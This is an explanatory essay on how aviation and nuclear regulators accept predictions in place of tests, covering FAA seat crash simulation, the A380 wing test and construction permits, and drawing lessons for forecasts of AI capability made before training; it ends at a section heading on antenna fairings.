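# Certification by analysis in aviation and nuclear licensing before construction, as precedents for AI capability forecasts

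## When a regulator accepts a prediction in place of a test

Certification by analysis is the practice of showing that an aircraft, or a part of one, meets a safety rule by calculation or simulation in place of some physical tests. Nuclear regulators rely on calculation even more, because when a company applies to build a reactor there is no plant to test, and they have to judge a model of how it would behave. AI developers now make a related kind of prediction when they estimate what a new model will be able to do before they train it. Some AI rules already attach duties to such estimates, which raises the question of how good an estimate has to be before a regulator can act on it. Aviation and nuclear regulators have dealt with their own versions of that question for decades.

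Regulators usually want a test where one is practical. In *Challenge Problem Overview for the Certification by Analysis Uncertainty Quantification Discussion Group* (2025), Bekemeyer, Geisbauer and colleagues, engineers from the German Aerospace Center, Boeing, Airbus and NASA, write that aircraft certification still rests on physical testing. They say certification by analysis aims to reduce testing selectively, with no loss of safety. One reason to reduce it is cost. Cook (2025), in *Enabling Model-Based Aircraft Certification*, estimates that certifying the Airbus A350-900 cost about 2.4 billion euros, roughly a fifth of the programme's budget. Other tests are hard to arrange whatever the budget. An operator cannot break the main cooling pipe of a working power reactor to see whether the fuel survives. An official deciding whether to allow construction also cannot wait for a test of the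 finished product.

For these reasons, aviation engineers are asking which of their existing tests they can drop, while reactor engineers never had most of the equivalent tests. Bekemeyer and colleagues point to nuclear power as the field where certification by analysis is already common, because testing is so risky and expensive.

Analysis does not replace measurement in either field. *Modelling & Simulation* (2020), a draft memorandum from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) on computer models of aircraft structures, calls "certification by analysis" a slightly confusing name because most applicants also use tests to check their calculations. EASA says simulation benefits safety because engineers can examine many more conditions on a computer than on a test rig. It also warns that modern software is deceptively easy to use and that inexperienced analysts can get plausible but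 wrong results from it.

### Checking a model: a loaded beam

The vocabulary for checking models is easiest to learn from a simple case. *V&V Example Problem* (Paez, Simons and colleagues, 2007), a set of teaching slides, uses a hollow, tapering beam 72 inches (1.8 metres) long. The beam sticks out from a support at one end, like a wing from a fuselage, and carries a load spread over its outer half. The analysts want to predict how far the tip sinks, with the larger aim of gathering some evidence that they could model a real wing. *Comparison of the V&V10.1 and V&V20 Modeling Error Quantification Procedures* (Eça, Dowding and colleagues, 2022) describes a beam of this kind that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers uses in its own standard.

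Verification means checking that a computer program solves its equations correctly. The analysts start with a straight beam, whose bending can be calculated exactly by hand. The program divides the beam into short elements, and the analysts confirm that its error shrinks as the elements get shorter. They then use shorter and shorter elements on the tapered beam until the answer settles at a tip deflection of about 0.1001 inches. With 68 elements the program gives 0.1006 inches, which is within their tolerance of half a per cent. They chose that tolerance because their measuring instruments have an error of about one per cent. They have not yet tested a real beam, and a program can pass verification even if its equations describe the world badly.

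Calibration means adjusting a model's parameters until it agrees better with measurements. The support in this example gives a little, like a stiff spring, and the analysts do not know how stiff it is. To find out, they load 20 straight beams on the same type of support and measure how far each one bends. They subtract the bending that a perfectly rigid support would allow and attribute the rest to rotation at the support. They then divide the turning force by the angle of rotation to get a support stiffness for each beam. The 20 values have a standard deviation of about 17 per cent of their average.

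Validation means checking a model's results against measurements of the real thing, for a stated use. Here the analysts load ten tapered beams that weren't used in the calibration and compare the measured deflections at four points with the predictions. Using separate beams matters because, as EASA warns, an analyst who adjusts parameters blindly may end up with a model that fits one set of test data and fails elsewhere. EASA also advises analysts to finish their predictions before they see the test results, so that nobody can adjust the predictions to match.

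Whether the beam model passes depends on the criterion. It passes the simplest one, because its predictions fall within 10 per cent of the average measurement at all four points. It also passes a second, which requires each prediction to lie within three standard deviations of the average measurement. It fails the last comparison, for which the analysts let the stiffness of the support vary as it did among the calibration beams and compute 20 sets of deflections instead of one. If predictions and measurements followed the same distribution, the gap between them would stay below a set multiple of the measured scatter 95 per cent of the time. Allowing for the small samples, Paez and colleagues require the estimated probability of staying below that limit to exceed 0.88 at two or more of the four points, and the model falls short at all four.

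So the same model, compared with the same ten beams, is valid by two criteria and invalid by another. Someone could reasonably use it to predict the average deflection, but not how far a single beam might stray from that average. Readers therefore learn little from a statement that a model "has been validated" unless they know the use and the criterion.

Uncertainty quantification means estimating how far a prediction may be from the truth and what could cause the error. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) separates natural variation from lack of knowledge. Small differences in stiffness between one metal beam and the next are natural variation. More study won't reduce them, though changing how the factory makes beams could. The analysts' treatment of the support as a simple spring reflects a lack of knowledge, because the real support behaves in a more complicated way that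 further experiments could reveal.

EASA wrote in 2020 that full statistical methods for handling uncertainty remained mostly in research and that companies did not use them at industrial scale to show compliance. Applicants mostly rely on pessimistic assumptions and a safety margin, the distance kept between a predicted value and the limit it must not pass. EASA mentions the option of setting a threshold, for example at 80 per cent of the maximum allowable strain, and running more tests if the calculated strain exceeds it.

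A model's validation domain is the range of conditions in which someone has compared the model with measurements. Its application domain is the range of conditions in which people intend to use its predictions. The validation domain of the beam model covers only one shape, one material and one load, so a prediction for a carbon-fibre beam, or for one twice as long, would be an extrapolation.

EASA illustrates the possibilities with aircraft examples. If a manufacturer tests the most severe load cases and calculates the milder ones, the application domain lies inside the validation domain and the calculation is well supported. If the manufacturer raises the permitted weight of an approved aircraft, some of the new conditions fall outside the validation domain. The old model may still be adequate, perhaps with a few extra tests, but EASA acknowledges that the decision depends on engineering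 judgement and can take much debate. If the manufacturer has tested bird strikes on metal and now wants to build in composite, the model needs new test data before anyone can rely on it.

Bekemeyer and colleagues define predictive capability as the use of a model, with its uncertainties, to predict what a physical system will do in conditions for which the model has not been validated. They add that these are the flight conditions in which manufacturers hope to skip the flight test. This is awkward for certification by analysis as a whole, because the extrapolation that produces the saving also creates much of the risk.

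### What a prediction can do in law

Regulators put predictions to at least four legal uses, and an error has different consequences in each.

In the United States, a manufacturer that has crash-tested a baseline aircraft seat may use a validated computer simulation, instead of another crash test, to show that a modified version meets the same rule. If the simulation is wrong, passengers may sit in a seat that would have failed a crash test. The protection against this is the modified seat's close resemblance to the tested one.

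A regulator can also accept a prediction as grounds for permission to build, with tests to follow. Under section 50.35 of the federal nuclear regulations, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may issue a construction permit before the applicant has supplied all the design information and completed research on certain safety features. The permit does not allow the applicant to operate the reactor. In a case before the U.S. Supreme Court (1961), the government had allowed a company to build, but not operate, an experimental type of reactor on Lake Erie, about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit. The company had to show reasonable assurance of safety in a final report before it could get an operating licence. A mistaken prediction at the construction stage can waste a great deal of money, but the regulator must make a second decision before the reactor can run and put the public at risk.

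Some predictions are never tested at full scale. The standard example is the prediction that a large reactor's emergency cooling would work after a major pipe break. Engineers calculate how the accident would unfold and check their programs against smaller experiments. No later full-scale test will correct a mistake, so the regulator has to rely entirely on the quality of the model, the experiments behind it and the safety margin.

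Finally, a prediction can trigger a duty. The European Union's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission once it knows that the computation used to train a model will pass a set threshold. The estimate helps the authorities decide which models to examine, but it does not prove that a model is safe or dangerous. Because a false alarm leads mostly to paperwork, a crude estimate can be good enough for this purpose even if it is far too weak for the other three.

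### Binding rules and guidance

Much of what regulators have written about models is guidance, not law. A binding rule sets what the applicant must achieve, such as the crash conditions an aircraft seat has to withstand. Guidance describes a method the agency expects to accept for showing compliance with the rule.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) publishes such guidance in advisory circulars. Its circular on seat simulation, *Methodology for Dynamic Seat Certification by Analysis* (2018), offers "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of compliance, so an applicant may propose another method. The FAA may demand more evidence if it learns that following the circular would not satisfy the regulation.

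The NRC's equivalent is the regulatory guide. The NRC says that compliance with its guides is not required and that it will accept other methods if they support the findings it must make before granting a permit or licence. According to the NRC's *Guidance Development*, however, a company may commit to following a guide as a condition of its licence. The guide is then binding on that company.

EASA's certification memoranda have less standing. The agency describes them as non-binding information, distinct from its formally adopted "acceptable means of compliance". EASA proposed the modelling memorandum in July 2020 and had not finalised it by 17 December 2025, when its *Overview of planned, under development, and final Certification Memoranda* listed it as under review following public comments. The memorandum's definitions come largely from engineering societies and are widely used, so the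 delay affects its legal weight more than its technical value.

Even the guidance leaves open the large question of how much confidence in a prediction is enough. Bekemeyer and colleagues set other engineers a practice problem, an antenna cover on the roof of a model airliner, and asked them to state how confident they were that it met the rules. They did not set a required level of confidence, which they wrote would take considerable further discussion with the certification authorities.

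### How developers train AI models, and what they forecast

A large language model is a computer program with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, the developer has the program predict each next fragment of a very large body of text and adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. The result is called a base model. Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen.

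Developers make the base model usable by training it further on examples of good answers and through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an automatic process strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* links a recent acceleration in measured capabilities to a period when developers used more reinforcement learning, built models that write out their reasoning, and used more computation for each answer. Epoch AI found no acceleration on an index drawn from WeirdML, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions.

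Forecasts made before training usually begin with a scaling law, a fitted curve relating a model's error or score to training computation, data or size. The podcast CoRecursive reproduces the best-known plots, which Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020. They show loss falling as a power law in each of the three quantities. For computation, a simple version is

L = a × C^(−b)

where L is the loss, C is the amount of computation, and a and b are constants that the developer fits to models it has already trained. On a graph with logarithmic scales this is a straight line. If b is 0.05, for example, ten times as much computation multiplies the loss by about 0.89. A developer can train a series of small models, draw the line through their results, and read off the expected loss of a model a thousand times larger.

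Effective compute is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms, so that models from different years can be compared on one scale. For example, if a new algorithm takes one day to reach a loss that used to take two days on the same hardware, each day of training with it counts as two.

A capability forecast is a prediction of what an AI model will be able to do, made before the model is trained. It may concern the model's loss, its score on a particular test, or a practical ability such as finding security flaws in software. Regulators care mainly about practical abilities, which take the most steps to predict from a scaling law. A forecaster has to estimate loss from planned computation, then test scores from loss, then what people could do with the model from its test scores, and each estimate may be wrong.

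In the engineers' terms, fitting a and b is calibration. The models already trained are the validation domain, provided the developer held some of them back from the fit to check it. The planned model lies outside that domain if it is larger than all of them. When the beam analysts moved from straight beams to tapered ones, they could rely on a theory of how solid materials bend, whereas a scaling law is a pattern in past results. A forecast based on pretraining alone also leaves out whatever later training will add.

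## Aircraft seats: simulated crashes in place of sled tests

To test how an airliner seat performs in a crash, a manufacturer bolts it to a sled, straps in a dummy and subjects the sled to a sharp, controlled change of speed. *Certification by Analysis* (Olivares, 2007) describes FAA-sponsored research that used the two standard crash conditions. One reaches 14 times the acceleration of gravity and mainly compresses the spine, while the other reaches 16 times and throws the dummy forward.

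The seat passes if it stays attached to the floor and the dummy's readings stay within legal limits. The load on the lower spine may not exceed 1,500 pounds (about 680 kilograms). On large aeroplanes the compression of the thigh bone may not exceed 2,250 pounds. The head injury criterion, a score calculated from the acceleration of the dummy's head, may not exceed 1,000. The formula is

HIC = (t₂ − t₁) × A^2.5

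where A is the head's average acceleration, in multiples of gravity, between the times t₁ and t₂, in seconds. Analysts use the interval that gives the highest score. Because of the exponent, doubling the acceleration over the same interval multiplies the score by more than five, so small differences between crashes can produce large differences in the result.

Manufacturers build seats in families whose members may differ only in the spacing of the legs or the position of reinforcements. Airlines also want customised cabins quickly, which Olivares gives as a reason for cutting physical tests. Simulation is most attractive when a new seat is nearly the same as one already tested on a sled.

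### How the permission arose

The FAA proposed the crash rule for small aeroplanes in December 1986. By its own later account, it said in the preamble that there was not yet a sufficient database to allow analysis in place of tests, but that the rule's wording left room for analysis once the techniques had improved. The version for large aeroplanes, quoted in Pellettiere's *Use of Dynamic Analysis Methods for Aircraft Seat Certification* (2012), accepts either dynamic tests or "rational analysis based on dynamic tests of a similar type seat". A manufacturer therefore can't use the analysis option to certify an entirely new kind of seat by calculation alone.

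Guidance followed more than sixteen years later. A consortium of companies, universities, research institutes and government agencies worked out a method, and the FAA published it in May 2003 as Advisory Circular 20-146. Pellettiere, the FAA's chief adviser on crash dynamics, says that after lobbying by the industry, Congress told the agency to work with manufacturers on reducing the cost of seat certification, and the circular was one result.

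The FAA replaced it with *AC 20-146A* (2018), the circular on seat simulation quoted in the previous section, and issued an amended version, Change 1, on 29 November 2024. EASA accepts the 2018 circular as a means of compliance, according to *EASA Aircraft Seat Certification Considerations* (2022), a guide by the training company Sassofia, so European manufacturers can use the method too.

### From the tested seat to the modified one

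The procedure starts with a baseline seat, usually the one in its family that the manufacturer expects to be most critical in a crash. This seat must pass the ordinary sled tests.

The manufacturer and the FAA then agree on a certification plan, which states what the model is for and how closely it must match the tests. The FAA publishes default tolerances. The two sides may agree on different ones for good reason, but they should do so before the programme begins. Otherwise a manufacturer could see how far its model was from the test results and then argue for a tolerance just wide enough to pass.

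Analysts next check the code. Crash software divides the seat into small elements and the crash into short time steps. Each step has to be shorter than the time sound takes to cross the smallest element, or the calculation can become unstable. Very small elements therefore make the program slow, and analysts sometimes add fictitious mass to them to allow longer steps. The FAA recommends adding no more than 5 per cent to the mass of critical parts and 10 per cent to others. Analysts also make the elements smaller until the answer stops changing much, as with the beam in the previous section. The FAA acknowledges that calculating the remaining error exactly is still a research problem for this type of program.

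To validate the simulation, the manufacturer compares it with the sled tests of the baseline seat. By default, the simulated peak loads on the floor, belts, spine and thigh bone should be within 10 per cent of the measured peaks, wherever those loads matter to the intended use. The simulated head injury score should be within 100 units of the measured score, and the head impact speed within 10 per cent. The start and end of the interval used to calculate the score should be within 5 milliseconds of those in the test.

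A matching peak is weak evidence by itself, because a simulation can reach the right maximum at the wrong moment or for the wrong reason. The FAA therefore recommends comparing the whole curve of load against time:

C = √(M² + P²)

Here M measures how far the two curves differ in overall size, and P measures how far they differ in timing. In the first of the FAA's two example simulations, the peak is 1,360 pounds against a measured 1,315, an error of 3.4 per cent, and the curve error C is 7.2 per cent. The second has a peak error of 0.3 per cent but a curve error of 60.4 per cent. An engineer who compared only the peaks would choose the second, even though it does not reproduce the crash.

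The circular also works through a complete example in which a dummy's head hits a foam-covered wall 25 inches in front of the seat. In the sled test, the head's acceleration averaged 65.3 times gravity over 20 milliseconds, and the head injury score was 700. The simulation gave a score of 650 and met the tolerances, some only narrowly. Its curve error for head acceleration was 9.8 per cent, and its scoring interval began 5 milliseconds too early, the maximum difference allowed.

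Other parts of the example are less reassuring. The simulation's average head acceleration was 12 per cent too low, and the circular sets no numerical tolerance for that quantity. The software company had no formal statement that it had verified its code, so the user attested that the program was acceptable. An engineer following the FAA's example could therefore pass with fairly little evidence that the code had been verified. However, the FAA allows the model to be used only for this seat geometry near a padded wall, with the same type of dummy and the same crash condition.

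Once the baseline model is valid for its purpose, the manufacturer changes it to represent the modified seat and simulates the crash again. The modified seat must meet the injury limits, and its structure must keep enough strength in reserve. The FAA defines the margin on a part as its strength divided by the load on it, minus one. Suppose a part can carry 2,800 pounds and carried 2,000 in the baseline design, a margin of 0.4. When the baseline margin is 0.5 or less, a modification may remove up to a quarter of it, so this part's margin may fall to 0.3 and its load may rise to about 2,150 pounds. If the baseline margin is between 0.5 and 1, the modification may remove up to half of it, and if it is 1 or more, the new margin must be at least 0.5. No modification may reduce a margin below 0.1. Manufacturers can therefore use simulation for larger changes when the tested seat was much stronger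 than it needed to be.

The last step is the validation and analysis report. It records the model's purpose, the test data, the assumptions and the source of the material properties. It also lists every part the analysts left out, with their reasons, and identifies the software and the computer. Pellettiere and Moorcroft (2023), two FAA crash specialists, explain in their presentation *M&S Issues in the FAA* that so much documentation is necessary because the inspector has no physical seat to examine and no test to witness. They also stress that the FAA approves the data for a particular case. It keeps no list of approved programs, so using well-known software is not enough for approval.

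### Leaving room for scatter

Two sled tests of the same seat do not give the same result. Olivares's programme ran 23 sled tests, most of them in repeated pairs, partly to measure this variation and base the validation criteria on it. The FAA now uses such variation to set a ceiling below the legal limit.

For the spine load, repeated tests of seat cushions typically vary by about 125 pounds either way, a total spread of 250 pounds. The FAA assumes that the results follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Nearly all of a normal distribution lies within three standard deviations of the average on either side, so the spread covers about six of them:

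250 ÷ 6 ≈ 42 pounds

In a normal distribution, 95 per cent of results fall below a point 1.645 standard deviations above the average. To keep that point at the legal limit, the average has to be no higher than

1,500 − (1.645 × 42) ≈ 1,431 pounds

which the FAA rounds to 1,430. It recommends that manufacturers use a simulation only if the predicted load is below this figure. It recommends the same ceiling for the measured load on any baseline seat that they use for validation.

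The same calculation applies to the head injury score. A typical variation of 200 units either way gives a spread of 400 and a standard deviation of about 67. Multiplying that by 1.645 gives a margin of 110, which lowers the limit from 1,000 to 890.

These ceilings allow for variation between tests. A model may also consistently predict values that are too low, so for one type of dummy, the Hybrid II, the FAA lowers the ceiling by the amount the model under-predicted in the baseline test. If the test measured 1,400 pounds and the simulation gave 1,350, the ceiling for later predictions falls by 50 pounds, from 1,430 to 1,380. In the head injury example, the simulation was 50 units too low, so the ceiling falls from 890 to 840. If the model over-predicts, the ceiling doesn't change.

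The current circular requires no deduction for the other main dummy, the FAA Hybrid III. It gives no reason for this exception, which the FAA's 2018 text did not make. Suppose a model's prediction was 50 pounds too low for the baseline seat, and the model makes the same error when it predicts 1,430 pounds for a modified seat. The true average would be 1,480 pounds, and on the FAA's figures about 68 per cent of tests would fall below the limit, instead of 95 per cent. The default tolerance permits a model to be 10 per cent too low, and such a model could predict 1,430 pounds for a seat whose average load was nearly 1,590.

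The head injury tolerances have loosened over time. In 2003 the FAA wanted simulated and measured scores to agree within 50 units. If the head would strike a different surface, both scores also had to be 700 or lower. Pellettiere reports that participants in a 2012 workshop complained that 700 was too conservative. By 2018 the tolerance was 100 units and the ceiling was 890.

The wider tolerance is easy to defend statistically. With a standard deviation of 67 units, a model that always predicted the true average would miss a single test by more than 50 units about 45 per cent of the time, and by more than 100 units about 13 per cent of the time. The old rule would have rejected many good models because of chance variation in one test. But a poor model can also match one test by luck, and a wider tolerance makes that more likely.

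### What the FAA will not accept

The FAA does not accept a model validated only against another validated model. Each model has its own errors, and without new measurements nobody can tell how much they have accumulated. The validation tests also have to resemble the intended use. Tests of a four-legged seat do not validate a model of a three-legged one, and forward crash tests do not validate predictions about vertical crashes.

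Nor does calibration count as validation. The FAA says it gives no confidence that the model can predict the response to untested conditions.

The FAA has little confidence that a model can predict failure if the applicant has compared it only with tests in which nothing broke or bent permanently. For instance, a calculation that treats metal as perfectly elastic may match a mild test very well, but it cannot represent metal that stays bent. The remedy is to test to failure, starting with many small samples of material, which are cheap enough to test in the numbers needed for statistics, and moving on to fewer tests of larger components.

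An applicant that changes the software version, the operating system or the computer should validate the model again. The 2003 circular called for this only if the change significantly altered the model's performance. It also said that the computer's numerical precision could affect how short the time steps needed to be, which is one way identical inputs could give different answers on two machines.

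Some modifications need a new sled test however good the model is. The main example is a significant change to the material of the fittings that hold the seat to the floor, or to how they transfer load. Joints and fittings are difficult to model because they carry high loads, have some looseness, and pass forces along paths that are hard to determine. If they fail, the whole seat comes loose. Moving only the attachment points usually doesn't require a new test, but a new cabin layout in which the occupant's head would strike at a much higher speed probably will.

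### How often manufacturers use it, and how well it works

Manufacturers were slow to take up the method. Nine years after the first circular, Farina (2012) reported in *Los Angeles ACO Experience*, an account from one of the FAA's certification offices, that two seat companies had "tested the waters" in the previous two years. The office had no experience of such projects and was not familiar with the circular. Pellettiere's summary of the 2012 workshop also gives a commercial reason. A company could take a new seat from design to product in three months, while modelling could take six. Companies already knew how to pass the tests and saw little reason to hire a modelling team.

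Pellettiere and Moorcroft report that by 2023 the FAA had approved small projects case by case. Several companies had asked for a broader approval covering their in-house modelling manuals, which would let them reduce the number of certification tests more routinely, and they were close to getting it. In 2025 Bekemeyer and colleagues still described the use of certification by analysis across the aerospace industry as limited and early.

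The evidence on accuracy is mixed. In Pellettiere and Moorcroft's example of a validation exercise, the simulated spine load was within 7.2 per cent of the test result, with a curve error of 5.8 per cent. The peak floor loads were all within 10 per cent, but the curve errors for the two rear floor loads were 14 and 20 per cent, above the usual limit. The circular allows the FAA to accept such misses if they do not affect the model's intended use, so a validated model may still get parts of the crash wrong.

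Their anonymised case studies from real projects are more worrying. In one, a company ran a simulation as if the FAA would rely on it, alongside a normal sled test. The simulation predicted that the seat would stay attached to the floor, but in the test it broke loose. The simulation missed this because the elements representing the floor fitting were too large to capture the failure. The company said the process had worked, since the test had caught the problem. The FAA replied that it had not, because the company was seeking approval for a process without that test. The FAA was right, because the fact that the test caught the problem is not evidence that the test can safely be dropped.

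Another company predicted a result at 95 per cent of the legal limit and then measured 50 per cent. The error was on the safe side but far outside the 10 per cent tolerance. The company had followed its own standard procedure for choosing element size. It then treated element size as another parameter to calibrate, proposing the size that brought the simulation close to the test without first checking that the result settled as the elements got smaller.

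In a third case, three teams modelled the same seat using a company's manual, to test whether it was detailed enough to produce consistent results. The company expected each team to predict the critical measurement within 10 per cent. Their predictions were 115, 60 and 85 per cent of the limit, so one team would have failed the seat and the other two would have passed it. At most one of the three predictions could have been within 10 per cent of the true value.

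Some errors had little to do with physics. One team built its model from early drawings while the test seat followed the final ones, because nobody had told the modellers that the design had changed. Another team assumed material properties because a supplier would not release the real ones, and sent the results to the FAA without saying so.

These cases show that experienced companies can make large errors while following written procedures, and that physical tests exposed several of those errors. Pellettiere and Moorcroft selected the cases to illustrate concerns, so they do not show how often simulations fail. The cases came from unfinished projects, and the errors did not lead the FAA to approve any unsafe design.

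Close agreement with a test can also be misleading. One applicant called its model perfect because the simulation and the test both gave 1,405 pounds, even though repeated tests vary by at least 100 pounds. Another predicted 1,450 pounds and reported being within 50 pounds of the test. The FAA had supplied three test results, 1,405, 1,350 and 1,305 pounds, and the applicant had compared its prediction with the highest. The prediction was almost 100 pounds above their average. A third applicant, working on a practice problem, said it needed the test data before it could start the model.

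Sled tests are also an imperfect standard. Farina describes a seat that passed its manufacturer's own test and then failed the official one. Pellettiere and Moorcroft note that, with some cushions, a one-inch difference in how far the dummy compresses the cushion before the run can change the spine load by 400 pounds, far more than the 125 pounds in the FAA's calculation, which assumes tightly controlled tests. A simulation could therefore match a badly prepared test and still predict the seat's performance incorrectly.

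The FAA has since sponsored work on a stricter treatment of error. Pilch (2024), in *Assessing the Concepts of Best Estimate Plus Uncertainty*, adapts a method from nuclear regulation to predictions of spine injury in aircraft seats. Analysts would correct each prediction for the model's known bias, estimate the remaining uncertainty, and give the regulator both the corrected prediction and the estimate. That uncertainty would include more than the ordinary scatter between tests.

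## Wings and antenna fairings: analysis supported by partial testing

A seat manufacturer can repeat a doubtful sled test, but an aircraft manufacturer usually loads only one complete airframe to its full required strength and may destroy it in the process. A wing also has to withstand far more combinations of weight, speed, fuel and gusts than engineers can reproduce on a test rig. According to EASA's draft memorandum on computer models, *Modelling & Simulation* (2020), manufacturers may prove strength by testing alone, but this is often impractical because it requires so many specimens. They normally test the severe cases and calculate the rest.

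### What the rule on proof of structure allows

Limit load is the greatest load engineers expect an aircraft to meet in normal service, and ultimate load is 1.5 times limit load. In a 2022 article for *Aerospace America*, the journalist Keith Button gives the example of a wing that must withstand 2.5 times the force of gravity and therefore has to stay intact at 3.75 times. EASA notes that safety factors like the 1.5 used here typically come from experience rather than from a calculation of probabilities.

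Under section 25.307 of the American regulations for large aeroplanes, and the European specification with the same number, manufacturers have to prove that the structure is strong enough in every critical load case. EASA's *Installation of Antennas on Large Aeroplanes (CS-25)* (2025) repeats the rule that they may do this by calculation only if the structure is of a kind "for which experience has shown this method to be reliable". Otherwise they have to test it.

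The condition depends on the method's record with similar structures. A manufacturer can't meet it just by buying newer software or modeling the wing with smaller elements. A calculation that is acceptable for a metal wing of familiar design may be unacceptable for a wing made of a new material.

EASA's guidance on the rule sorts structures by how closely they resemble tested ones. New structure usually needs fresh tests up to ultimate load. Similar new structure shares its main design features and materials with a tested design, so a few extra tests may be enough. Derivative structure is nearly the same as a tested design, and its manufacturer can often rely on calculation backed by the earlier tests. *Additional information and links*, a handout from a 2026 aeroelasticity conference, quotes guidance that the applicant should identify the reasons for any disagreement between tests and calculations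 and take "appropriate action", which leaves open whether to repeat the test.

### The A380 wing

Airbus began loading a full-size A380 airframe in Toulouse in late 2004. The wing passed the limit-load tests, and engineers then raised the load towards 1.5 times limit load. In February 2006 the wing broke at between 1.45 and 1.5 times limit load, between the inboard and outboard engines, with its tip bent 7.4 metres upwards. AIN's *Airbus thinks it has overcome A380 structural test failure* (2006) reports that both wings cracked simultaneously, so a chance flaw in one of them is an unlikely explanation.

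Airbus's head of engineering told FlightGlobal that the failure was within 3 per cent of the target and that this showed the accuracy of the company's computer model. He also said that, according to the model, the wing had no margin at ultimate load, because Airbus had been saving weight. Airbus engineers had earlier planned to continue testing after the ultimate-load test to measure the wing's spare strength.

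The airframe on the rig had the first set of wings Airbus built. The company had since refined the design for later aircraft, partly because they would be heavier. Its head of engineering expected the failure to require "essentially no modifications". Airbus would calibrate the model against the test and then use it to show that the production wing was strong enough. The following month Flight International reported that the co-chief executive of EADS, Airbus's majority owner, had ruled out a second test, though he thought Airbus might add some minor local reinforcement.

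EASA told FlightGlobal that it could not comment on the failure because Airbus had not yet officially briefed it on the cause. It said that the analysis and testing to show that the structure met the 1.5 factor would be complete before certification. EASA certified the aircraft in December 2006. The press reports from February and March 2006 do not explain what EASA finally accepted as proof, or how much it relied on the calibrated model and how much on any reinforcement.

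There is a good case for Airbus's interpretation. Before the test, its engineers predicted the strength of a large, complicated structure to within about 3 per cent. EASA gives 5 per cent for deformations and 10 per cent for strains as commonly accepted differences between calculation and test, and breaking strength is generally harder to predict than either. The correction was also small, since a part that breaks at 1.45 times limit load needs about 3.4 per cent more strength to reach 1.5. The test also let engineers compare a model of a whole wing with measurements taken up to the point of collapse, which they can rarely do.

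But the rule is meant to establish whether the wing can carry ultimate load, and the model wrongly predicted that it just could. The 3 per cent error mattered because the wing had no calculated margin. With a calculated margin of 5 per cent, the same error would have left the wing about 1.5 per cent stronger than it needed to be. If a model is equally likely to slightly overestimate or underestimate a wing's strength, a wing with a calculated margin of zero has about an even chance of failing its test.

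The calibrated model also had less independent support than the original, because Airbus had adjusted it to match the test and the match no longer counted as validation. A test to destruction finds only the weakest part. The rest of the wing had carried at least 1.45 times limit load, but the test had not shown that it could carry 1.5. If Airbus strengthened the section that broke, another part would become the weakest, and engineers would have to rely on the model to identify that part and estimate how much it could carry.

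The test was therefore strong evidence that Airbus could calculate a wing's strength to within a few per cent, but it did not show that the production wing met the requirement. Approval without a second test was reasonable if the production wing's calculated strength exceeded the requirement by more than the error that the test had just revealed. Airbus did not give that margin in its statements at the time.

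The wing later developed a different problem in service. The Conversation reported in 2012 that engineers had found cracks in a Qantas A380 during repairs after an engine explosion. The cracks were in the rib feet, L-shaped brackets that connect the ribs inside the wing to its skin. Each aircraft has about 4,000 of these brackets. In January 2012 EASA ordered inspections of 20 early aircraft. Almost all of those inspected had cracks, and EASA extended the order to all 68 in operation. Airbus said that the ribs were not a main load-bearing structure and that the aircraft were safe to fly. EASA warned that the cracks could weaken the structure if nobody found and repaired them.

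Some of the cracks were hairline cracks around bolt holes, which The Conversation links to stresses from how workers assembled the wing. Others, at the edges of the brackets, were more severe and may have come from fatigue, the gradual growth of cracks under repeated loads. The 2006 test applied a single rising overload and was not designed to find damage from years of flying, so the cracks are not evidence that Airbus had miscalculated the wing's ultimate strength. But a model that predicts ultimate strength well may not predict fatigue.

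### How far a model can move from its tests

In its modelling memorandum, EASA expects more evidence the further a model's use goes beyond its tests.

A manufacturer that tests the severe loads and calculates the milder ones stays inside the validation domain only if it has picked the right loads to test. Manufacturers often use the model itself to pick them, so if the model doesn't reveal a weak part, the tests may not reveal it either. EASA therefore asks applicants to use the test results to check both the model's numbers and their choice of critical cases.

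If a manufacturer raises the permitted weight of an approved aircraft, the application domain lies partly outside the validation domain. The situation was similar for the A380's production wing, which Airbus had altered for heavier aircraft after building the test wing. EASA expects the existing model to remain usable in such cases, though it may need updates and sometimes a few tests of particular features. But the applicant and the agency first have to agree that the old and new designs are similar enough. Willem Doeland, a structures specialist at EASA, told Button that the need for tests grows as a design moves away from what the agency is comfortable with.

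Small changes can also add up. Five successive increases of 2 per cent raise a load by more than 10 per cent. EASA asks applicants to investigate the cumulative effect of minor changes and, if necessary, to validate the model again. This matters for aircraft that stay in production for decades. In 2006 Airbus's head of engineering expected the company to extrapolate from the A380 tests to new versions for the next 40 to 50 years.

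When the application domain lies wholly outside the validation domain, as when a model validated against bird strikes on metal is applied to composites, new test data may not be enough. Damage starts and spreads differently in composites, so engineers will probably also have to change the model, verify it again and reassess its errors. Changing a model's theory can also take it outside its validation domain, even if the aircraft stays the same. EASA gives the example of replacing the doublet-lattice method, a simplified way of calculating air loads, with a more detailed simulation of the airflow. The new method may well be better, but it still needs its own validation.

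For some subjects the regulations are more specific about when analysis can replace testing. After minor changes to landing gear, manufacturers may calculate the effects instead of repeating the shock-absorption tests. Flutter, a vibration in which the airflow and the flexing of the structure reinforce each other, can tear an aircraft apart. Manufacturers must flight-test for it unless they show that a design change has an insignificant effect on flutter.

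EASA wants manufacturers to withhold validation data from the analysts, starting at the preparation stage. Before the test, Airbus predicted that the wing would reach ultimate load. The test disproved this, and it was a fair test of the model because the prediction came first. The calibrated model was not tested in the same way, because Airbus did not plan to break a second wing.

Manufacturers can get more independent evidence by testing at several scales. The FAA and EASA both recommend working up from small samples to large components, and EASA wants predictions compared with measurements at each level. If the predictions are right for the small pieces but wrong for the complete wing, the analysis is probably wrong about how the pieces work together. Repeated tests at the lower levels also help engineers estimate natural variation, which they cannot do from a single wing.

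The memorandum was still not final in 2026. Garcia, one of EASA's structures experts, listed it under future developments in a presentation that year, *Aeroelastic certification with EASA*.

### Antenna fairings: simulating the air around a small change

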